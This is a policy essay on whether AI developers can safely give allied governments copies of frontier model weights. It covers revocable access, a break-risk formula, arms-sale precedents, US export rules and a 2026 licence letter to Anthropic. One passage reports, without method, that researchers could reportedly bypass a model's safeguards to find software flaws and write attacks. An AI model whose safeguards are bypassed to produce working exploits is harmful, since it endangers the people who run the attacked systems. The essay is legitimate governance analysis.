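A Norwegian defence ministry could pass every security check this year and, after an election, answer to ministers to whom the developer would never have supplied model weights. The check covers only the server room and government in place at the time, and the weights can still exist after both have been replaced.

### What a developer can take back

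A developer can revoke access that depends on its continuing cooperation. It can disable an account, or shut down a hosted service as long as it still controls the servers, even if they are in an allied country. It can also cut off use of an encrypted copy by withholding the next key, if the hardware needs a fresh key from the developer each time it loads the model. That works only while the hardware keeps its operators from reading the decrypted weights, and on an air-gapped network somebody has to carry each key in.

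Once a ministry has a readable copy of the weights, the developer can't revoke it. The contract may require the ministry to delete the copy on request, but the developer can't verify that nobody kept another.

A government that loses its account keeps the answers it already received, including any software flaws the model found for it, but it can't ask the model anything new.

The two kinds of access therefore call for different threat models. A developer that gives Norway an account can assess the current Norwegian government and withdraw access later if its assessment changes, but a developer that gives Norway a copy of the weights has to consider every government that might hold them while they are still valuable.

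### How much of the value a break exposes

A simple estimate shows how much this matters. Suppose a break with the ally, meaning a change after which the developer would no longer supply it, comes at a constant rate of h a year. Suppose also that the copy's value shrinks steadily at a rate of d a year. The chance that the break comes in a short interval dt after t years is he^(−ht)dt, and the share of the original value left by then is e^(−dt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future dates gives the expected share of the value that a break exposes:

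∫₀^∞ he^(−ht) × e^(−dt) dt = h ÷ (h + d)

The result describes a race between the break and the copy's obsolescence. If the value halves every year, d is about 0.69. If it halves every ten years, d is about 0.069. With h at 2%, the expected shares are:

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.69) = 0.03, or 3%

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.069) = 0.22, or 22%

| Yearly rate of a break | Value halves every year | Value halves every ten years |
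| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 2% | 3% | 22% |
| 5% | 7% | 42% |

These rates are illustrative, and a real break rate would rise and fall with politics. The formula also covers only one delivery. Suppose an ally receives a new model every year and each model loses half its value in a year. On average, the ally's newest copy is then worth 72% as much as a new one. If the chance of a break is 2% a year, the chance of one within ten years is 18%, so the expected exposure over the decade is about 13% of a new copy's value, compared with 3% for a single delivery.

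People disagree about how quickly a copy of the weights loses its value. Those who expect fast decay argue that newer models overtake a frontier model within months. AISI found that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If a copy kept its full value for seven months and lost all of it when a free equivalent appeared, a 2% break rate would expose only about 1%.

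People who expect slow decay are usually thinking of how dangerous a model is, which doesn't depend on how it ranks against other models. A model that can find flaws in hospital software today will still be able to find them in 2031, and some hospitals will still be running that software. Better models will help defenders fix many of the flaws, but software updates don't protect against biological weapons. Even so, a copy such as the one in Oslo adds much danger over a decade only if the capability stays scarce, because it adds little once anyone can download an equally dangerous model.

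It is unclear whether frontier capability will stay scarce. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a workshop memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, describes one future in which open models remain competitive for most purposes and another in which a few laboratories pull far ahead. The first would make the one-year half-life more plausible. In the second, a former ally's old copy could remain better than any other model that government could get, even after the developer had replaced it several times.

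### Iran's F-14s and Turkey's F-35s

In the 1970s Iran was one of America's closest partners in the Middle East. The Shah's government ordered 80 F-14s, then the US Navy's newest fighter, and had received 79 by the end of 1978. No other foreign country ever bought the jet. Revolutionaries overthrew the monarchy in February 1979, and in November militants took the staff of the American embassy hostage. The new government flew the F-14s in its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, and Iran still had some flying in the 2020s, long after the US Navy had retired its own.

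The revolution came about three years after the first deliveries. A model delivered on the same schedule would have kept 12.5% of its value by then if that value halved every year, and 81% if it halved every ten years.

The United States kept some influence over Iran's F-14s because they needed American spare parts. An embargo grounded many of the jets, and the Pentagon later shredded retired F-14s to keep parts away from Iran. Running a model takes chips, electricity and engineers, but none of these has to come from its developer. Whoever holds the model can also copy it, whereas Iran never had more than 79 F-14s.

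Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme was easier to carry out. According to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*, Turkey joined the programme in 1999 and planned to buy 100 jets, but agreed in 2017 to buy S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. Lockheed Martin formally handed over Turkey's first F-35 in June 2018, but the jet stayed in the United States for pilot training. The first S-400 shipment reached Turkey on 12 July 2019, and five days later the Trump administration announced Turkey's removal from the programme. Six of Turkey's jets are still stored in the United States.

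The United States kept control of Turkey's F-35s because the jets had never left the country. Expelling Turkey from the program still meant finding new suppliers, because Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's components.

Turkey remained in NATO and had not become an enemy, but the Pentagon was concerned that Russia could learn about the F-35 if Turkey operated it alongside an S-400. An ally that held model weights could create a similar problem by putting Chinese equipment on the same network. Its copy would then be less safe, even if its attitude to the United States had not changed.

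Revoking access also left the two governments able to repair their relationship. In July 2026 President Trump said he would lift the sanctions the United States had imposed on Turkey in 2020 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he announced that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s and would get F-35s. But the State Department said that its position had not changed and that American law bars the sale while Turkey has the missiles (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*).

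### Russia and Greenland

Most political changes among allies are much smaller than a revolution. EU members have disagreed about Russia for years, and one election can switch a country's side. Slovakia gave Ukraine 13 MiG-29 fighters in spring 2023. Robert Fico became prime minister again that October, and within days his government stopped sending weapons from the army's stocks, but Ukraine kept the fighters it already had.

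A change of government can affect an intelligence service too. In February 2018 Austrian police raided the country's domestic intelligence agency. The interior minister came from the Freedom Party, which had a cooperation agreement with Vladimir Putin's party, United Russia. A court later found most of the searches unlawful. Other European services reportedly reduced what they shared with Austria, but they could not recall what they had already sent. Austria remained an EU member in good standing throughout, so a developer that checked only for EU membership would have missed the change.

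In the Greenland dispute, the United States made demands of a fellow NATO member. Trump wanted to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) reports that he at one point refused to rule out military or economic measures. In January 2026 he wrote that "anything less than US control is unacceptable", according to Gulf News' *Don't want to be owned by US*. On 22 September, American, Danish and Greenlandic leaders signed a security agreement that lets the United States expand its military presence on the island but leaves it under Danish sovereignty. *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Denmark's foreign minister said the deal "removes all uncertainty" over the territory but that trust in the United States needed rebuilding.

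Unlike Iran, Denmark remained an ally of the United States, and the two countries settled the dispute by negotiation. But a developer with weights in Copenhagen would have had to ask what Danish courts and ministers might do with American property if the threats became more serious, a question few developers would have considered in 2023.

### When Washington is the side that changes

In December 2025 the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, which had reportedly once helped the NSA spy on European leaders, expressed concern about American conduct in its annual public assessment. *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) says the United States uses its economic and technological strength as an instrument of power, "also against allies and partners". It adds that the possibility of American military force, even against allies, "is no longer ruled out".

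High North News' *Denmark Sees US As Potential Security Concern* reported that Danish intelligence had never before labelled the United States a potential security concern. Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen of the Royal Danish Defence College called the change "almost a seismic shift", according to ArcticToday's *Danish intelligence recasts U.S. as security challenge in seismic shift*.

The assessment is worded more mildly than some of the headlines. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service gives far more space to Russia, which it accuses of waging hybrid war on NATO. It describes American radars in Greenland as central to detecting missiles aimed at the United States. It also warns that international attention to Greenland raises the risk of espionage against Denmark, but does not name the likely spies. The press had already reported that American agencies had orders to collect more intelligence on Greenland.

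An official writing a threat model for Denmark's use of AI could therefore reasonably include the United States. The threat model would barely cover weight theft, since Denmark has no frontier model to steal. The official would worry more that an American company could read Danish government prompts, or that Washington could order the company to stop serving Denmark. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the June 2026 directive could push other countries to develop their own models. The workshop memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance observes that these countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner.

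The same worry applies to weapons. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, reports that Canada and others had become sceptical about buying F-35s that would depend on maintenance in the United States.

This puts the developer and the ally in direct conflict. The developer wants Denmark to have an account, which it can close if Danish politics changes. Denmark may want a copy of the weights because American politics can change too. Each wants the other to bear the risk of a breakdown in relations, and each can cite recent events to support its concern.

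A promise of assured access could narrow the gap. The United States could, for example, guarantee Denmark continued use of a model in return for security commitments, but it would be hard to make that guarantee credible. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their cloud services, and in 2025 it promised to keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. A frontier developer that did the same with its weights would reassure Denmark, but it would also create another copy abroad that had to be secured.

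### Treaties, warnings and arms sales

One objection is that institutions outlast governments. The Greenland agreement has no end date, and an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and take on Denmark's obligations, according to TimesLIVE's *What to know about signed agreement between Trump, Denmark and Greenland* (2026). The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* builds on a 1951 defence agreement and is meant to "reinforce" the "permanent nature" of these arrangements. Denmark's parliament approved it by 109 votes to 0, according to CBS News' *Greenland security deal with U.S. and Denmark OK'd by Danish lawmakers*.

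Laws can also restrain leaders. The Daily Sabah opinion article *Will pragmatism overcome sanctions in Turkish-American diplomacy?* points out that the American law on Turkey and the F-35 gives the president no power to waive it. Congress would have to act to end the separate sanctions, and Democrats will control it from 3 January 2027, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump says Turkey agreed to scrap Russian S-400s* (2026).

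NATO's history supports the objection. Members other than the United States have together spent about 1,400 years in the alliance since 1949, and none has become an American enemy as Iran did. A looser count of breaks might include France's departure from the joint military command in 1966, Greece's in 1974, the American arms embargo on Turkey in 1975 and Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. Four breaks in 1,400 years is a rate of about 0.3% a year, which would expose 0.4% of a copy's value if that value halves every year and 4% if it halves every ten years. On this record, 2% is pessimistic for a typical NATO member.

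The record is a limited guide to the future because, for nearly all of those years, the American commitment to NATO was much less in doubt than it is now. Agreements can also end when the government that signed them falls. Iran had a defence agreement with the United States and belonged to CENTO, a regional alliance, but its revolutionary government left CENTO within weeks of taking power.

Another objection is that breaks between allies usually come with warning. Turkey confirmed its talks with Russia in November 2016, 32 months before its removal from the F-35 programme. There was much less warning in Iran. On the last day of 1977, President Carter praised the country as an island of stability, and in August 1978, five months before the Shah left, the CIA judged that it was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation.

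Warning of a political break is most useful when the developer can still revoke access. If the ally already holds a copy of the weights, the developer can only stop sending new ones. Stopping a year before the break halves the exposed value if models lose half their value each year, but reduces it by only 7% if they take ten years to lose half. The ally may also see the break coming and have time to copy the weights somewhere the developer doesn't know about.

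Finally, critics can say that this reasoning would forbid most arms cooperation. Any ally that buys a fighter might one day have a hostile government, yet the United States sells fighters to dozens of countries because it values stronger allies more than it fears that one will turn hostile, as Iran did. The estimate is compatible with that policy because it covers only the risk, not whether the benefits outweigh it. But most modern weapons depend on continued support from the seller. An F-35 would become less useful to a former ally if the United States withheld parts, software updates and maintenance. Readable weights would keep working without such support, which makes them more like the complete plans for an aircraft than the aircraft itself. Governments do share such plans, but with fewer countries and for stronger reasons.

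## What export rules meant by a trusted ally

In January 2025 the US government published a list of 18 foreign destinations, including Norway and Britain, whose companies could receive the weights of a frontier model without applying for a licence each time. The officials who wrote it were judging how likely weights were to pass through Norway or Britain to a country like China, not whether either government might want the weights for itself. The list is therefore not an official finding that those two governments are safe to leave out of a threat model, though a developer could easily read it that way.

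### The control on closed weights

The list was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a week before President Biden left office. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. It had controlled advanced AI chips since 2022, and the rule extended the controls to model weights.

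The rule added an entry to the US control list, numbered ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. An operation is a single step of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 chip manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ of them a second in real training, so 30,000 such chips would take about three months to reach the threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

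The bureau exempted open models and let the threshold rise as they improved. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a database copy of the regulatory text, includes a note that 4E091 does not cover a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open one. If matching it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be controlled. The bureau was therefore trying to control weights only while they offered something people couldn't already download.

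Above the threshold, a developer needed a licence to send weights to any country, including allies. So did anyone who moved them from one foreign country to another, or passed them to a new user within the same country. The rule still applied if a recipient fine-tuned or compressed the weights. It also covered weights that foreign companies had produced on advanced chips subject to US export controls. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris could have needed American permission to sell the weights to a customer in Brazil.

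The bureau imposed no new restrictions, however, on using a model over the internet through an API, so a British ministry could keep sending questions to a model in California without anyone applying for a licence.

The bureau included allies because it thought any export of weights, by creating another copy, raises the risk of "theft or diversion to countries and end users of concern". (Diversion means passing a controlled item from an approved recipient to an unapproved one.) It thought some risk remained even where "the destination is a U.S. ally with a robust export control system", since a thief can copy weights and immediately send them anywhere.

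### Who was on the list

The bureau used two tests to pick low-risk destinations. The government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. Neither test mentions a defence treaty or what the country's own intelligence service might do.

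The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Some law-firm summaries, including ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, leave out France, but the official list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), includes it, along with the United States.

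| Group | On the list | Left off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five Eyes, apart from the United States | All 4 | None |
| NATO, apart from the United States | 12 of 31 | 19, including Poland, Portugal and Turkey |
| European Union | 10 of 27 | 17, including Poland, Austria and Greece |

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the listed places "a set of allies and partners" in its press release. The list included Ireland and Taiwan, which had no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and left out Poland, a NATO member since 1999. A developer can therefore infer little from the list about how far Washington trusted each government politically.

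The rule also split the EU's single market, in which companies are supposed to trade freely across borders. When it came out, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about its limits on chip sales to some member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They focused on chips because few European companies expected to receive frontier weights.

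### What a trusted recipient still had to do

The rule let any "entity" headquartered in a listed destination, or whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in one, receive weights through a waiver called License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. The recipient had to keep the weights outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China and Russia. For recipients from anywhere else, the bureau would refuse a licence by default, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

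Even a British or Norwegian company had to store the weights in a facility that met the data centre security requirements in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748.

Paragraph 14 sets a baseline for the building and its networks. The facility must meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor must confirm this every year. The server core cannot have windows, and the site needs either guards who patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator must also carry out a threat analysis covering the "capabilities, intentions, and opportunity of an adversary", which is a version of the capability-and-intent test. Few operators in Oslo would think to include the Norwegian government as an adversary in that analysis.

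Paragraph 15 deals with the weights themselves. The operator must keep them on dedicated machines that hold no other organisation's data, and must limit how fast information can leave through every connection that reaches them. If a connection is fast enough to carry the whole file out within six months, it may offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For the one-terabyte example model, the cut-off works out at about half a megabit per second:

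8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds = about 0.5 million bits per second

A video call usually needs more than that, so nearly every useful connection to the weights would have had to go through such an API.

Paragraph 18, on staff, requires the operator to check anyone who can enter without an escort against American sanctions lists and for past work in Macau or an embargoed country. The operator should turn away people who have worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence service of one of those places. An engineer who had spent ten years at GCHQ or in Norwegian intelligence would pass both checks. The paragraph also calls for a general programme against insider threats, which a careful operator could use to look for links to allied services too, but it doesn't call for that.

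These conditions would have hindered covert theft by an ally as well as by China. But none of the three paragraphs names confidential computing, so the conditions offered less protection against a state that orders the operator to cooperate.

No recipient ever had to show that it met the standard, because the government stopped enforcing the rule before the compliance deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies a year, until January 2026, to comply with the three paragraphs.

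### When the host government wants the weights itself

The bureau sorted recipients of weights by where they were headquartered, but a government's legal power over a data centre depends largely on where the building is. A recipient's headquarters can be in a trusted country when its data centre is not, or the reverse.

| Who holds the weights, and where | License Exception AIA | Whose police can enter the building |
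| --- | --- | --- |
| Norwegian company in Oslo | Available | Norway's |
| Polish company in Oslo | Not available | Norway's |
| American company in Warsaw | Available | Poland's |
| Polish company in Warsaw | Not available | Poland's |
| British company in Abu Dhabi | Available | The United Arab Emirates' |

Polish police could serve the same order on either Warsaw data centre. The bureau let an American company keep weights in Warsaw without a licence, which would have made little sense if it had been worried about what the Polish government might demand.

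Headquarters make more sense as a guide to the risk of diversion. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. A Chinese company's data centre in Oslo might worry Washington, and a rule based only on location would have missed it. Headquarters also matter somewhat for government demands. An American parent company can challenge a Polish order and ask Washington for help. A British parent with weights in Abu Dhabi may receive orders from both London and the Emirates. A developer choosing a data centre therefore has to consider both the operator's nationality and the data centre's location.

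The rule is less clear about whether a ministry could use the exception in its own right. The phrase "ultimate parent company" suggests the drafters had businesses in mind. Yet the annex on data centres mentions a "government entity" and "military and intelligence entities", so "entity" can evidently include public bodies. The bureau also limited a neighbouring exception, for chip manufacturing, to private-sector users, which it defined to exclude firms controlled by a foreign government. It put no such limit on the exception for weights. A Norwegian ministry in Oslo therefore probably qualified, though the wording leaves room for argument.

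Whether a ministry qualified for License Exception AIA would have mattered if Norway had demanded a copy of a model's weights. Suppose an American developer stored weights with a Norwegian data centre company, and a ministry ordered the company to hand them over. Passing weights to a new user within Norway counted as a transfer that needed a licence or an exception. If the ministry was an "entity" and its server room met the conditions in the three paragraphs, the exception would have permitted the transfer, and the company could not have cited American export law as a reason to refuse. If the ministry did not qualify, the company would have had to break either Norwegian or American law. The export rule did not require the developer's consent in either case, although the developer might have had other remedies under its contract or in a Norwegian court.

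Of the three storage paragraphs, paragraph 14 comes closest to addressing this problem. It requires procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". Since police seize property, the drafters may well have had host governments in mind. But the requirement covers hardware, so it would apply to officers who took the servers and perhaps not to an order to copy a file, which would leave the chips in place.

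The annex contains one broader power. Operators seeking approval as validated end users, the bureau's term for trusted data centres, had to keep controlled items away from any military or intelligence body, in any country, that the bureau warned them about. In theory the bureau could have named an allied service. But this requirement was not a condition for receiving weights under License Exception AIA, and it would have helped only if the bureau already suspected the ally.

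The bureau seems to have treated the listed governments mainly as guards, since it chose them partly for their measures against diversion. It could also have asked them for promises, as it did with countries outside the trusted list, which could receive up to double their normal allocation of chips if their governments assured the United States that they would protect them. For example, it might have asked Norway to promise not to order a data centre to hand over weights without first telling the United States.

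The export rules did not address legal demands for weights from allied governments, partly for a practical reason. Export law binds the companies that ship and receive goods, and a US regulation cannot stop Norway's parliament from passing a disclosure law. Still, a developer that met every condition for a site in Oslo would have learned a fair amount about its protection against Chinese theft, but almost nothing about whether Norwegian authorities could obtain its weights with a warrant.

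### Withdrawn in practice, still in the regulations

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule, and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

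AGORA marks the rule as defunct, which is true in practice but not quite in law. The rule's official record, Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), links it to a planned rulemaking titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". But eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the exception and its storage condition on 7 August 2026. A developer that sent frontier weights to London that week would have been relying on the government's promise not to enforce its own regulations. A later administration could presumably drop that promise much faster than it could write a new rule.

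The trusted list therefore remains on paper, but it gave allies no protection the next time Washington restricted a model.

### The letters of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary channel between AI developers and the government for releasing frontier models. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a wider restriction.

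The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them.

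Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic said the organisations that could now use Mythos 5 were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

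Under the Diffusion Rule in 2025, "trusted" described destinations, so a British company could receive a whole frontier model because it was headquartered in Britain. In late June 2026, the word described particular organisations instead. A Norwegian engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but the Norwegian agency that defends Norway's power grid apparently could not.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
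| --- | --- | --- |
| What needed a licence | Moving the weights of the most advanced closed models | Any foreign access to Mythos or Fable, including through an API |
| Which developers | All | Anthropic |
| Position of allies | Companies from 18 destinations could receive weights without a licence | No exemption for any country |
| A developer's foreign employees | Exempt if permanent staff of a company from a listed destination | Needed a licence, until the letter of 26 June for Mythos 5 |
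| Stated danger | Theft or diversion to countries of concern | Diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia |

The letter in the last row cut off British officials as completely as Chinese ones, but as far as the published accounts go, the department did not accuse any ally of wanting to misuse the models. Mayer Brown reports that the letter had two legal grounds. One was an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, so the problem with a British user was what might reach Russia or China through that user. The other was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

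Nationality was a rough test for that danger. A method of bypassing a model's safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a Norwegian one, and a Russian service could use a stolen American login. The department could reply that American police and courts can reach users in the United States more easily than users abroad, and that a worldwide requirement is easier to write in a hurry than one with 18 exceptions.

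Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. If that was the main motive for the letter, a developer can infer little from it about how Washington views its allies.

The first letter would also have restricted negotiated access. Most staff at Britain's AISI are foreign persons under US export rules. If Anthropic had kept the models running under the letter's terms, it would have needed a licence to let those staff test either model, even for the safeguard flaws that had prompted the letter.

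### Legal doubts

Mayer Brown questions several parts of the department's reasoning, beginning with whether a model is a controlled item at all. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights, but the letter seemed to treat the model itself as technology, without identifying the product the model was needed for.

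A bigger difficulty is that the letter treated remote use as an export, although the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had that power.

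The department had also stretched the provision on military intelligence, which applies to named countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the department used it to require a licence for every foreign person. But the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

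Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The requirement ended while these questions were still open, and a court may now see little left to decide. The department could therefore try the same approach again. Mayer Brown suggests that it might instead publish a general control, under a temporary category for newly sensitive items, once it has decided which capabilities worry it. A published control would at least tell developers in advance which models were covered and give allies a text to negotiate over.

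### How allies responded, and what came next

Reported allied responses, such as the Canadian prime minister's warning to the G7, mostly concerned dependence. The Five Eyes ministers' August communiqué included a promise on timely access to frontier models. It does not present that promise as a response to the June letter, but officials who had recently seen two models become unavailable had an obvious reason to want it.

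An ally that planned around the 2025 list would have learned in June 2026 that the list covered the delivery of weights to companies but gave no right to keep using a model on American servers. A readable copy of Mythos 5 in London would have kept running, so the episode gave allies a better argument for asking for weights.

The US government still grants trusted status in other ways. A July 2026 rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), lets the government agencies of the United Arab Emirates, including its defence ministry, receive advanced chips without a licence. The Emirates were not on the 2025 list. The July rule does not cover weights, but it explicitly names a foreign government as an approved recipient, which the exception for weights never did. It also refers to the section on chip licences that the Diffusion Rule rewrote, so parts of that unenforced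 rule evidently still serve as a framework.

The July rule's approval for Emirati government agencies excludes state-owned companies and contractors, so the rule does not treat the Emirati state as a single trusted body. G42, an Emirati AI company, has a separate approval that ends on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau says otherwise. The end date lets Washington review the company's conduct, but G42 will presumably keep the chips it already has, which could run a copied model just as well as a licensed one.

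## Deciding by kind of access instead of by country

The 2025 export list sorted recipients of weights by country, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated all foreigners alike. A developer or government could instead base its conditions on how an ally would get access, the workload (training, testing or serving a model) and where the model would run.

### Trusting allies

The best argument for trusting allies is that the United States needs their chip industries and electricity. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan dominate essential stages of chipmaking, and that Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity. He thinks a frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as a city of a million people. He also notes that the United States already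 shares highly sensitive intelligence with its Five Eyes partners, who had to show that they could protect it.

Few people seem to want to trust allies unconditionally. The 2025 rule required secure data centres even in Britain, and Belfield would keep the main computing clusters in the United States. The main drawback of trusting a government with readable weights is that the developer can't recall them if it has misjudged that government or its successor.

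### Excluding every foreign state

The June order is the clearest real example of exclusion. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defended the order as a last resort against a company that had refused to fix or withdraw a model with weak safeguards. Sacks's defence concerned the model rather than what Britain or Norway might do with it. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

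A better argument for exclusion than the one Sacks gave is that officials can restore access they wrongly refused, as the Commerce Department did after 18 days, but nobody can take back a leaked copy. Exclusion also spares officials from predicting Polish elections or interpreting British surveillance law.

This argument is much stronger for weights than for use. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not cover foreigners who use a model through an API. It would still cover Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the model. But a government could withhold weights from allies and still let allied hospitals use the model, which would avoid many of the June order's drawbacks.

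R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Inspectors can trace a chip by its serial number, but every copy of a file is identical. Some of the measures described below are meant to address this by tying the weights to particular chips.

### What exclusion costs

Keeping all weights at home means doing without foreign electricity and data centres. Brookings reports that connecting a large data centre to the American grid can take years in some places. Some counties have already stopped new construction, and some state legislatures are considering wider bans. But Brookings says the United States is still among the fastest in the world at getting power to new sites. Keeping weights at home would therefore probably make expansion slower and more expensive, but it wouldn't stop it.

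The cost of distance depends on the task. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and London is about 6,000 kilometres from Virginia, so the minimum delay for a question and its answer is:

2 × 6,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.06 seconds

Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer won't notice. A program that makes 1,000 short requests, one after another, would lose a minute.

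Exclusion can also deprive developers of outside testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had by then declined twice within a month to submit a model for testing.

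A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a reasonable case for a short delay, even if AISI is completely trustworthy, but a long delay would defeat the purpose of pre-release testing. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

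Excluded allies may also build their own models or buy them elsewhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares frontier models with GPS, which the United States could deny to others in a crisis. That possibility helped persuade Europe to pay for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

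The available substitutes are weaker, at least for hacking and cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. An ally that switched to Kimi K3 could run it without American permission, but would depend on China for the next version.

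### Setting conditions

Brookings comes closest to advocating conditional access. It says the relevant question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what terms, though it has not yet published its answers. The Commerce Department also moved slightly in this direction. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes a 26 June letter in which the department found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5.

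The best argument for deciding by kind of access is that the same ally can be fairly safe with one kind and dangerous with another. Britain's AISI can test a model on OpenAI's servers without getting near the weights, but weights stored in a London data centre are within reach of British police. A single rule for Britain would either leave the weights in the data centre exposed or rule out the tests.

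The main drawback is that somebody has to design and check the conditions, which can fail. Several of them also rely on hardware that is unfinished or has not yet withstood an attack by a determined state.

### Keeping training at home

A developer can serve its released models abroad and keep training and unreleased models in its own country. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights during serving, explains that serving spreads across rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites. But the weights stay the same through millions of requests, which makes them easier to lock down than weights that change throughout training.

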